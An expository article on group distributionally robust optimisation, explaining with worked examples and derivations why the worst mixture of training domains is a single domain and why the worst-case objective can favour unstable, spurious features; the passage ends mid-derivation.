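# Group distributionally robust optimisation over training domains, and why it can rely on unstable features

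## What problem is group DRO meant to solve?

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains machine-learning models on data from several known sources. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, whereas group DRO minimises the error on whichever source the model handles worst, so that the model still works if the mix of sources changes after training. It is now used well beyond image classification. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists language modelling across topics, choosing how much text from each source goes into a language model's training, fitting models to the preferences of different groups of people, and distillation, in which one model learns from another.

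### What an average hides

Training data rarely come from one place. Photographs come from different countries, medical records from different hospitals, sentences from newspapers and restaurant reviews. Each such source or condition is a *domain* (many papers say "environment"). Write $P_e$ for the probability distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ in domain $e$. A model $f$ turns an input into a prediction, and a loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how bad the prediction is: 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, say, or the squared distance from the true value. The *risk* of the model on domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

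$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), pools the examples from all domains and minimises the average loss over the pool. If domain $e$ supplies $n_e$ of the $n$ examples, that average is

$$\sum_e \frac{n_e}{n}\,\hat R_e(f),$$

where $\hat R_e(f)$ is the average loss on the examples from $e$. Each domain therefore counts in proportion to the size of its sample, and the size of a sample is often an accident. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical case: the weights reflect how often doctors happened to order each combination of tests at the time, and clinical practice changes.

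A model can do badly on a small part of the data with hardly any effect on its average accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds image dataset by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of water or land, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so getting all 56 wrong would lower a model's average training accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points. Their ERM-trained network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background.

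Training on text from other sources can even do harm. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) measured this with perplexity, a score for how badly a language model predicts text (lower is better). On Yelp reviews, a model trained only on Yelp reviews scored 32, while one trained on a mixture of 10% Yelp reviews and 90% newswire sentences scored 43. Minimising average loss favours good prediction of the most common kind of sentence, which in the mixture was newswire.

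### Stable and unstable features

The average can also mislead when every domain is large. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a neural network is trained to tell pictures of cows from pictures of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network reaches a low training error by labelling green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels, and then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach.

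Now suppose the pictures come from two countries. In the first, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture; in the second, 90%. The background is a good guide to the animal in both countries, but the difference between the figures is evidence that the link between cows and grass depends on where the pictures were taken. The animal's shape has the same relation to the label in both countries. Shape is a *stable feature*, meaning that this relation holds in every domain under consideration, including domains that nobody has sampled. Background is an *unstable feature*, often called spurious, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes between domains.

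Suppose that each country has as many camels as cows, and that camels stand on green in 20% of the first country's pictures and 10% of the second's. A green picture then shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. Someone who sees only the background should give different odds in the two countries, so no single rule based on background is best in both. A rule based on shape doesn't have this problem. Arjovsky and colleagues build on this contrast by looking for an *invariant predictor*, a model built on a representation of the input (the features it extracts) for which the same final predictor is optimal in every domain.

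Pooling data from different domains hides how a correlation varies between them. If two equally large sets of cow pictures are combined and 85% of the cows stand on grass, the combined set doesn't show whether that percentage differed between the original sets. Researchers often pool data on purpose. For example, the original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled it so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers.

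Whether a feature is stable depends on the range of domains considered. If every future picture came from farms like those in the two countries, the background would be a usable feature. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) defines a relationship as invariant if it holds across all the domains in a chosen set, so a different set can make a different relationship invariant.

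The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports that a commercial image tagger labelled a cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence but missed a cow on a beach. The paper also describes a controlled test using pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild, at 20 sites in the American Southwest. A classifier got 19.06% of pictures wrong at the sites where it had trained and 41.04% wrong at new sites, though the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. Cropping removes most of the scenery, yet the error rate still more than doubled at new sites, so scenery cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera angle also change from site to site.

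The gap also appears in newer models. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) used African camera-trap images to train a small add-on for CLIP, a model that learned from pictures paired with text. The adapted model scored 84.77% on images from the African dataset and 16.17% on an American one. Both the species and the backgrounds differ between the two datasets, so the drop doesn't measure background reliance alone.

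### Two goals

People who want a "robust" model may want either of two things, and the literature often runs them together.

One goal is a model that does well under any re-weighting of the domains already seen. For example, a hospital group may have records from five hospitals and expect the share of patients at each to change, while the patients within each hospital stay much the same. The future distribution is then a mixture $\sum_e q_e P_e$, where $P_e$ is the distribution at hospital $e$ and the unknown weights $q_e$ are non-negative and sum to one. Group DRO minimises the largest risk on any single domain. This guards against every such mixture because, as *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) notes, the worst mixture is always one of the original domains.

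The other goal is a model that does well on domains nobody has seen, where a correlation may have weakened or reversed. Arjovsky and colleagues state it as minimising

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R_e(f),$$

where OOD stands for "out of distribution" and $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains all possible domains. The training data come from only a few of them. They mean "all" quite literally: the set includes hypothetical conditions, even one in which someone has switched off the Sun. (When they come to prove things they restrict it, for instance by requiring that the noise in the label stay within a finite range.)

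This maximum can't be computed from data, because most of the domains it covers have supplied none, so we need an assumption about how the training domains relate to the unseen ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* states that generalising to arbitrary domains is impossible, and that choosing a set of test domains means making assumptions. It assumes that the differences between training domains show the kinds of change to expect at test time, but that the test-time changes may be larger. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that one stable relation underlies all the domains and that the training domains differ enough to reveal it.

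The cows and camels example shows how the two goals differ. With the numbers above, a classifier that looks only at the background is right 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. Its accuracy on any mixture of the two lies between those figures, so it does respectably on the first goal. But in a third country, where 10% of the cows and 90% of the camels stand on grass, it is right only 10% of the time, which could not happen on any re-weighting of the first two countries. Arjovsky and colleagues criticise group DRO on the grounds that an objective aimed at the first goal can select an unstable feature and so miss the second.

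### From robust optimisation to groups

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much a newsvendor should stock when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Soyster proposed robust optimisation, which uses no probabilities and guards against the worst value in a set, but it received little attention until the late 1990s. Because robust optimisation treats every value in the set alike, however unlikely, its decisions can be too cautious to be useful. DRO also plans for the worst case, but over probability distributions. It chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss across a set of distributions, called the *uncertainty set*.

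What should go into the set? A common answer is a ball, meaning every distribution within some distance of the one that produced the training data. Bagnell (2005), in *Robust Supervised Learning*, brought this way of thinking to supervised learning, with a bounded change in the test distribution and an algorithm that wraps around existing learning methods. The usual measure of distance is an f-divergence,

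$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\right)\right] \le \delta,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$, $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, and $\delta$ sets the size of the ball. The choice $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Other authors use the Wasserstein distance, which counts how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

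An advantage of f-divergence balls is that they don't require knowing which domain each example came from. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) points out that US law mostly forbids lenders to ask loan applicants about race, so a lender may not have the group labels. But an f-divergence ball lets an imaginary adversary raise the weight of any example independently of the others, so the adversary picks the examples with the highest loss, whatever the cause.

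*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves that if the loss counts classification errors, ranking models by their worst case over an f-divergence ball gives the same order as ranking them by average error, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%. The worst case comes from shifting weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, so the worst-case error depends only on the overall share of errors.

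A closely related set, all subpopulations that make up at least a fifth of the data, illustrates this. Suppose model A errs on 4% of the data, all of it from one small clinic where the model is always wrong, and model B errs on 5%, spread evenly over all clinics. The worst fifth of the data for each model contains all its errors, so the error rate there is 20% for A and 25% for B. This worst case therefore favours A, even though A is always wrong at one clinic. The worst case over clinics favours B, because the highest error rate at any clinic is 100% for A and 5% for B.

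Optimising for the worst case over a ball of distributions around the training distribution can also give too much weight to noisy examples. Duchi and colleagues call the worst case over all joint shifts of inputs and labels "frequently too conservative", since an example's high loss may come from noise in its label rather than from a neglected population. In language modelling, Oren and colleagues found that the hardest subpopulations consist of the most unusual sentences. In their toy example, a model optimised for these subpopulations gives high probability to an ungrammatical sentence.

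The solution is to reweight only whole groups. In *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, the statisticians Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014) had already fitted linear regressions to maximise the explained variance in the worst group of observations. One of their examples predicts the next minute's movement of the euro–dollar exchange rate from the last five minutes of twelve financial instruments, using 60 predictors and more than half a million training observations. Ordinary least squares on the pooled data did very well at the start of the training period, then got worse, and did much worse on later data. The maximin fit, which used three equal blocks of the training period as its groups, was steadier and did about as well on later data as in training.

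Hu and colleagues took the same step for classifiers. The user sorts the examples into groups, for instance by the time and place of collection, and assumes that only the proportions of the groups will change. They tested this on a letter-recognition dataset, with the classes as groups. Under the worst shift in proportions they allowed, the error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for the ball and 22.5% for the group version. But the group version raised ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. Oren and colleagues used topics found by automatic clustering as the groups, and corrected for how hard each topic is. The newswire text had raised perplexity on Yelp reviews by 11 points, and this method removed 5.5 of them.

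Sagawa and colleagues then applied the method to large neural networks for images and text, using an algorithm that trains on small batches of examples. Their uncertainty set contains all mixtures of the given groups. In Waterbirds, these groups are the four combinations of bird and background rather than different sources of data. Putting more weight on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water can weaken or reverse the link between bird and background. In the cow example, by contrast, every mixture of the two countries has between 80% and 90% of cows on grass. The objective is the same in both cases, so whether it guards against a reversed correlation depends on how the data are divided into groups.

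## Why is the worst mixture of domains always a single domain?

Group DRO is meant to protect a model against every future mix of its training domains. With $m$ domains, the possible weight vectors $q=(q_1,\dots,q_m)$, non-negative and summing to one, form a simplex $\Delta$. With two domains it is a line segment and with three a triangle, and each corner, or vertex, puts all the weight on one domain. The objective is

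$$\min_f\;\max_{q\in\Delta}\;\sum_{e=1}^m q_e R_e(f).$$

For any model $f$, the inner maximum gives the mixture of domains on which $f$ does worst. The outer minimum then gives the model that does best on its own worst mixture.

A model's risk is its expected loss. Drawing an example from the mix means choosing domain $e$ with probability $q_e$ and then drawing from $P_e$, so the model's risk on the mix is the sum of the domain risks, each weighted by $q_e$. In the terms of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, risk is linear in the distribution.

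### The proof for a fixed model

Hold the model fixed. Its risks on the $m$ domains are now just $m$ numbers; call the largest $M$. Since $R_e(f)\le M$ for every domain and no weight is negative,

$$\sum_e q_e R_e(f)\;\le\;\sum_e q_e M\;=\;M.$$

So no mix has a risk above $M$. Putting all the weight on the worst domain gives a risk of exactly $M$, so the maximum is $M$, at a vertex. For example, if a model's risks at three hospitals are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, an equal mix of patients gives a risk of 0.15. A mix with 80% from the third hospital and 10% from each of the others gives 0.255, and only the third hospital on its own gives 0.30.

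Sagawa and colleagues state this briefly, as a standard fact about linear programs. The argument assumes nothing about the model and almost nothing about the loss, so it holds for a deep network as well as for a regression line. If two domains tie for worst, every mixture of those two is equally bad, but each domain alone is still among the worst mixtures.

The argument does need a criterion that behaves like an average, and the variance of the loss doesn't. If a model's loss is always 0 in one domain and always 1 in another, the variance is 0 in each domain but 0.25 in an equal mixture, so the worst mixture is the equal one rather than a single domain.

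The worst mix for regret is also a single domain, even though regret is not linear in $q$. A model's regret on a domain is its risk there minus the lowest risk that any model in the class achieves there. On a mix, we subtract the lowest risk that any one model achieves on the whole mix. One model can do no better on the mix than a separate best model for each domain, so this lowest risk is at least the weighted average of the domains' minimum risks. Regret on a mix is therefore at most the weighted average of the domain regrets, which cannot exceed the largest of them. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) proves this alongside the known result for squared error.

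Since the two maxima agree for every model, they also agree after minimising over models. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, state this as their Proposition 1:

$$\min_f\;\max_{q\in\Delta}\sum_e q_eR_e(f)\;=\;\min_f\;\max_{e}\,R_e(f).$$

The left side ranges over infinitely many test distributions but the right side ranges over only $m$ training domains, which makes the worst case easier to test. Freni and colleagues estimate worst-case performance over all mixtures by drawing fresh samples from each training domain, without testing the mixtures themselves.

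Protection against every mixture of the training domains is the same as protection on each of those domains, so robustness to infinitely many distributions is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that for some users of group DRO, only the training domains matter. But they write that allowing mixtures does not seem to add any constraint for people who want a model to work in new domains.

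### Why this does not mean training on one domain

Which domain is worst depends on the model, and the model changes during training, so group DRO does not simply find the hardest domain and train on that.

Take a model that outputs the same number $\theta$ for every input, with squared error as the loss. In the first domain the correct label is always 0, and in the second it is always 1. The risks are

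$$R_1(\theta)=\theta^2,\qquad R_2(\theta)=(\theta-1)^2.$$

The second domain has the higher risk when $\theta$ is below 0.5, and the first does when $\theta$ is above 0.5. The larger of the two risks falls until $\theta=0.5$ and rises after it, so group DRO picks $\theta=0.5$, with a risk of 0.25 on both domains. Training on the first domain alone gives $\theta=0$ and training on the second alone gives $\theta=1$, each with a risk of 1 on the other domain. The ERM solution depends on the sample sizes. If 90% of the examples come from the first domain, ERM picks $\theta=0.1$, and its worst risk is 0.81.

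*Worst-case low-rank approximations* gives an example of acting on the misreading. The task is to find the single direction that captures the most variance in three-dimensional data. The three coordinates have variances 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in the first domain, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 in the second. The second domain is harder because its best direction captures 0.6 of the variance, compared with 0.9 in the first. That direction is the third coordinate, which captures no variance in the first domain. Pooling the two domains equally picks the first coordinate, which captures none in the second. The worst-case solution is a direction between the first and third coordinates that captures 36% of the variance in both domains.

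### The least favourable mixture

A group DRO model can still be the best model for one particular mixture. To find that mixture in the $\theta$ example, we reverse the order of choice by first fixing the mixture, with weight $q$ on the second domain, and then choosing $\theta$ to minimise the risk. The risk is $(1-q)\theta^2+q(\theta-1)^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $\theta=q$, where the risk reaches its minimum of $q(1-q)$.

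| Weight $q$ on the second domain | Best $\theta$ for the mixture | Lowest risk on the mixture | That model's risk on its worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The equal mixture is the *least favourable mixture*, the one whose smallest achievable risk is highest, and it lies in the interior of the simplex. The model that achieves this risk is $\theta=0.5$, which is also the group DRO model, and the risk of 0.25 is the group DRO optimum.

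This is consistent with the vertex result, which concerns a fixed model. At $\theta=0.5$ the two domains have equal risk, so every mixture, including the vertices, has a risk of 0.25. If $\theta$ moves slightly in either direction, one vertex becomes strictly the worst.

Proposition 1 of Sagawa and colleagues gives general conditions for this agreement. The loss must be continuous and convex in the model's parameters, meaning that on the straight line between any two parameter settings it never rises above the line joining its values at the ends. The set of allowed parameters must be convex, closed and bounded. Write $h(\theta,q)=\sum_e q_eR_e(\theta)$. Whoever chooses second has the advantage of knowing the other choice, so

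$$\max_q\min_\theta h(\theta,q)\;\le\;\min_\theta\max_q h(\theta,q)$$

holds for any loss. Under the stated conditions the two sides are equal. Call their common value $V$, let $\theta^*$ be a group DRO model and let $q^*$ be the weights of a least favourable mixture. Then

$$V=\min_\theta h(\theta,q^*)\;\le\;h(\theta^*,q^*)\;\le\;\max_q h(\theta^*,q)=V.$$

The two ends are equal, so both inequalities are equalities. The first equality means that $\theta^*$ minimises the risk on the mixture $q^*$, and the second means that $q^*$ is a worst mixture for $\theta^*$. Such a pair is called a *saddle point*, meaning that changing only the model cannot lower the risk and changing only the mixture cannot raise it.

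It follows that every domain with positive weight in $q^*$ has the same risk under $\theta^*$. Let $M$ be the largest domain risk of $\theta^*$. Since $q^*$ is a worst mixture, $\sum_e q^*_eR_e(\theta^*)=M$, and because the weights sum to one,

$$\sum_e q^*_e\,\bigl(M-R_e(\theta^*)\bigr)=0.$$

No term in this sum can be negative, so each must be zero. Every domain with positive weight therefore has a risk of exactly $M$. Group DRO equalises the risks of these domains and gives zero weight to any domain with a lower risk.

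Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, derive the same weights differently. They restate the objective as finding the smallest number $L$ such that some model keeps every domain's risk at or below $L$. In standard constrained optimisation, each of these limits has a multiplier, which measures how much the solution would improve if that limit were relaxed slightly. These multipliers are the mixture weights. A domain whose risk is below $L$ has a multiplier of zero, because relaxing its limit would not improve the solution.

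Equal domain weights do not generally give the least favourable mixture. Multiplying the second risk in the $\theta$ example by four gives $R_2(\theta)=4(\theta-1)^2$. The two risks are then equal at $\theta=2/3$, where both are about 0.44. The mixture that produces this model has weight 2/3 on the first domain and 1/3 on the second. Equal weights would give $\theta=0.8$ and a worst risk of 0.64. Sagawa and colleagues point out that the right weights depend on the solution, so replacing group DRO with ordinary training on a reweighted dataset requires solving an equally hard problem to find them.

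Minimising risk on a mixture with the right weights may not give the group DRO model if several models fit that mixture equally well. Suppose a model's risks on two domains are $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Every model then has a risk of 0.5 on the equal mixture, but only $\theta=0.5$ is the group DRO model.

Neural networks fail the convexity condition because their loss is not convex in the parameters, so the group DRO model may not be the best model for any mixture. *MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) recovers the result by searching over functions instead of parameters. Its theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and convex in the model's output, and that the class contains every function whose outputs stay within a fixed bound, which is an idealisation of a very flexible model. Under these assumptions, some best model for the least favourable mixture also solves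 the group DRO problem. With squared error or cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label), the best model for a mixture is unique, which also removes the uniqueness problem.

For cross-entropy, the lowest risk on a mixture is the average uncertainty about the label once the input is known, and for squared error it is the average variance that remains. The least favourable mixture is therefore the one where, by these measures, the label is hardest to predict from the input.

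In the cows and camels example, suppose the model sees only the background. The background predicts the animal less well in the first country, where a green picture shows a cow with probability 0.8, than in the second or in any mix of the two. The least favourable mixture is therefore the first country alone, and the model trained with group DRO gives green pictures a 0.8 chance of showing a cow. Its cross-entropy is about 0.50 in the first country and 0.36 in the second, which has zero weight. So group DRO sometimes coincides with training on one domain, but only because the resulting model does better on the other.

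Thudi and Maddison turned the theorem into a method. They fit a separate model to each domain, use those models to estimate the least favourable weights, and then either train a new model on the weighted data or combine the separate ones. They tried it with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on census income data and on annotations of celebrity photographs. When label frequencies differed moderately between groups, test accuracy was 2.3% to 5.9% higher, in relative terms, than with equally balanced data.

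### What the guarantee covers

If $f^*$ solves the group DRO problem and $M^*$ is its worst domain risk, then for every mixture of the training domains

$$\sum_e q_eR_e(f^*)\le M^*,$$

and no other model in the class has a lower worst case. Both statements are about *population* risk, the expected loss over a domain's whole distribution. Training only sees a finite sample from each domain, and Sagawa and colleagues stress that a low worst-group loss on the training examples need not carry over to new examples from the same groups.

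Minimising the bound can also increase the risk on the mix that actually occurs. In the original $\theta$ example, suppose that 10% of future data will come from the second domain. The group DRO model has a risk of 0.25 on this mix, while $\theta=0.1$ has a risk of 0.09. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that focusing on the worst case is often unnecessarily conservative, because nobody expects an opponent to choose the real test conditions. This objection is fair when the future mix is roughly known, but it is weaker when each domain is a group of people, because those in the worst-served group face that group's risk whatever the overall mix.

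The guarantee does not cover changes within a domain. Suppose that 90% of a hospital's patients are routine cases, on which the model's risk is 0.05, and 10% are complicated cases, on which it is 0.55. The hospital's risk is 0.10. If complicated cases rise to half of its patients, the risk becomes 0.30, even though neither kind of patient has changed. Reweighting whole hospitals may not reproduce this shift, because each hospital enters the mixture with its original blend of patients.

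For this reason, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) adds a second layer to the uncertainty set, which lets the distribution within each group change as well as the group proportions. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also treats each group's distribution as uncertain.

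The narrow set has advantages, though. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) considers a Kullback–Leibler ball large enough to cover a wide range of demographic mixes. Such a ball also contains distributions in which the features and labels within each demographic group have changed arbitrarily, whereas group DRO changes only the groups' proportions.

But reweighting whole groups can be too rigid even for questions about proportions. Suppose a lender has two demographic groups of borrowers and wants to know what happens if the first group's share rises among people who repay but stays the same among people who default. Putting more weight on the first group raises its share among both those who repay and those who default. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* notes that such a shift has no natural group DRO counterpart. The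 lender could cover it by forming four groups, one for each combination of demographic group and outcome, much as Sagawa and colleagues did with birds and backgrounds.

The guarantee does not generally extend to a new domain. Suppose we add a third domain to the original $\theta$ example, and the correct label in this new domain is always 2. The group DRO model predicts 0.5, so its risk there is 2.25, nine times its guaranteed maximum. If the label in the new domain is always 0.5 instead, the model's risk there is zero. This domain is not a mixture of the first two either, since their mixtures contain only the labels 0 and 1, but its average label lies between theirs.

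Freni and colleagues give conditions under which the bound extends to such in-between domains. For squared error, the inputs must have the same distribution in every domain and the labels must be equally noisy. The bound then covers any domain in which the average label for each input is a weighted average of the training domains' values, with the same weights for all inputs. If the noise differs between domains, the bound can fail. For example, if the labels in the new domain average 0.5 but have a variance of 1, the model predicts that average exactly and still has a risk of 1.

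The set of mixtures is also small. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* observes that it has at most one direction of variation per domain, however many pixels or words the inputs contain. With two countries, the mixtures form a line segment, which some later methods extend past its ends by allowing slightly negative weights. In the cow example, the third country, where only 10% of the cows stand on grass, lies far outside the segment, so the group DRO bound does not apply there.

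## Why can the worst-case objective prefer an unstable feature?

Group DRO gives no guarantee in a country where most of the cows stand on sand. The model will still do well there, and on any other background, if it has learned to recognise the shape of the animal. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that minimising the worst training risk can instead favour an unstable feature. They support this with a linear regression small enough to solve by hand and a proposition that connects the worst case to a weighted average of the domain risks.

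### A cause and an effect

The regression predicts a number $Y$ from two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Three equations, run in order, produce the data:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+\mathcal N(0,1).$$

Here $\mathcal N(0,v)$ is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $v$. An arrow means the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. For instance, $X_1$ could be a heater's setting, $Y$ the room temperature and $X_2$ a thermometer reading, each measured relative to its usual value.

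The two training domains have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. In the second domain the heater settings vary more and the room follows them less closely, but the thermometer works equally well in both. Least squares gives these coefficients:

| Features used | General formula | $\sigma^2=10$ | $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
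| $X_1$ and $X_2$ together | $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both domains, so $X_1$ is the stable feature and $X_2$ the unstable one. The coefficients in the bottom row differ between domains because least squares weights each feature in inverse proportion to the variance of its error in predicting $Y$. That variance is $\sigma^2$ for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$, so the thermometer gets more weight when the room follows the heater less closely.

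A predictor can also be the same in every domain and still be useless. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a regression with no features, which always predicts zero, is invariant.

The model should be ready for future domains that replace the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$ in any way, including one that fixes $X_2$ at $10^6$. The noise in $Y$ may also change, as long as its variance stays below some finite limit, but the average of $Y$ for a given value of its cause has to stay the same.

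$\hat Y=X_1$ is the only linear predictor with a finite worst-case risk across all these domains. If a predictor gives $X_2$ any weight, some domain has an $X_2$ large enough to make the error arbitrarily large. If it ignores $X_2$ but multiplies $X_1$ by anything other than 1, a large $X_1$ has the same effect.

### What group DRO selects

Take a linear predictor $a_1X_1+a_2X_2$, and write $\varepsilon$ for the noise in $Y$ and $\eta$ for the noise in $X_2$. Then $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$ and $X_2=X_1+\varepsilon+\eta$, so the prediction error is

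$$Y-a_1X_1-a_2X_2=(1-a_1-a_2)X_1+(1-a_2)\varepsilon-a_2\eta.$$

The three terms on the right are independent and have mean zero, so the expected squared error is the sum of their variances:

$$R_{\sigma^2}(a_1,a_2)=\sigma^2\left[(1-a_1-a_2)^2+(1-a_2)^2\right]+a_2^2.$$

The bracket is never negative, so the risk never falls as $\sigma^2$ rises. The risk is strictly larger in the $\sigma^2=20$ domain for every predictor except $(a_1,a_2)=(0,1)$, where the bracket is zero and both risks are 1. Minimising the larger risk therefore means minimising the risk in the $\sigma^2=20$ domain.

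Setting $a_1=1-a_2$ makes the first square zero and leaves $20(1-a_2)^2+a_2^2$, which is smallest at $a_2=20/21$. The group DRO solution is therefore $(1/21,\,20/21)$, which is the ordinary least-squares fit for the $\sigma^2=20$ domain.

The next table compares it with other predictors. The last two columns are domains outside the training data, one where $\sigma^2$ is only 0.1 and one where $\sigma^2=10$ but $X_2$ is fixed at $10^6$.

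| Predictor | $(a_1,a_2)$ | $\sigma^2=10$ | $\sigma^2=20$ | $\sigma^2=0.1$ | $X_2=10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | $(1/21,\,20/21)$ | 0.930 | 0.952 | 0.907 | $9.1\times10^{11}$ |
| ERM, equal sample sizes | $(1/16,\,15/16)$ | 0.918 | 0.957 | 0.879 | $8.8\times10^{11}$ |
| Stable predictor | $(1,\,0)$ | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Copy $X_2$ | $(0,\,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | $1.0\times10^{12}$ |
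| Always predict zero | $(0,\,0)$ | 20 | 40 | 0.2 | 20 |

Group DRO puts slightly more weight on the unstable feature $X_2$ than ERM does, because $X_2$ is most useful in the domain with the higher risk. Equal risk across domains also doesn't show that a predictor is stable. Using $X_2$ itself as the prediction gives exactly the same risk in both training domains, whereas the stable predictor's risk is twice as high in one as in the other.

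Freni and colleagues describe a more general version of this behaviour. With squared error, no model's risk in a domain can be lower than the variance of the label noise there. Suppose the best model for the domain with the noisiest labels has no higher risk in any other domain. Then no model can have a lower maximum risk, and group DRO learns the regression function of the noisiest domain. In the heater example, the label noise given both features has variance 0.909 in the first domain and 0.952 in the second, and this small difference is enough to make group DRO learn the second domain's regression function.

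### What the choice costs

On the training data, the stable predictor's worst risk is 20, which is 21 times that of the group DRO model. But if the thermometer breaks and always shows $10^6$, the group DRO model predicts a temperature of about 952,000. The stable predictor ignores the reading, so its risk doesn't change.

The thermometer can also stop being useful while it still works. When $\sigma^2$ is small, the heater setting determines the temperature almost exactly, so using the thermometer mostly adds measurement error. The group DRO model has a risk of $(\sigma^2+400)/441$ and the stable predictor has a risk of $\sigma^2$, so the stable predictor is better when $\sigma^2$ is below $10/11$, or about 0.91.

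These two failures differ greatly in size. If only $\sigma^2$ changes, the group DRO model's risk stays below 0.952 for every $\sigma^2$ under 20. Even at $\sigma^2=1000$ it is only 3.2, against 1000 for the stable predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues write that robust learning works well here for $\sigma$ between 10 and 20, while their own method works well for all $\sigma$. That comparison is misleading when measured by squared error, because the group DRO model is the better of the two whenever $\sigma^2$ exceeds 0.91. Its unbounded worst-case risk comes entirely from changes to the equation for $X_2$.

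Yet that equation is the same in both training domains. The best coefficient on $X_2$ varies slightly between them, from 0.909 to 0.952, but neither domain includes a faulty thermometer. That possibility comes from the choice of which future domains to consider.

If the variance of the thermometer's noise rises from 1 to $v$, the group DRO model's risk becomes $(\sigma^2+400v)/441$, which exceeds the stable predictor's risk only when $v$ is greater than $1.1\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2=10$, the noise variance would have to become more than eleven times as large before ignoring the thermometer gave a lower risk. It therefore makes sense to use the thermometer if only ordinary wear is expected, but not if it is likely to break or be swapped for another instrument.

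Other authors make a similar distinction. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that a causal model, unlike a set of predefined groups, specifies which equations may change and which stay fixed. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) contrasts group DRO, which interpolates between the shifts seen in training, with invariant learning, which is meant to extrapolate them.

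### From the worst case to a weighted average

The regression is a single case. To explain it, Arjovsky and colleagues use a general result, their Proposition 2, about the objective

$$R^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)=\max_e\,\bigl(R_e(f)-r_e\bigr),$$

where the *baseline* $r_e$ is a constant that allows for how hard domain $e$ is. Group DRO is the case in which every baseline is zero. According to the proposition, there are non-negative weights $\lambda_e$ for which any minimiser of this objective is a stationary point of $\sum_e\lambda_eR_e(f)$. A stationary point is one where the gradient is zero, so that no small change to the model raises or lowers the weighted risk to first order.

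Like the earlier derivation of the mixture weights, the proof lowers a ceiling on the risks as far as possible, but the ceiling $M$ now applies to the adjusted risks:

$$\min_{f,\,M}\; M\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_e(f)-r_e\le M\ \text{ for every training domain } e.$$

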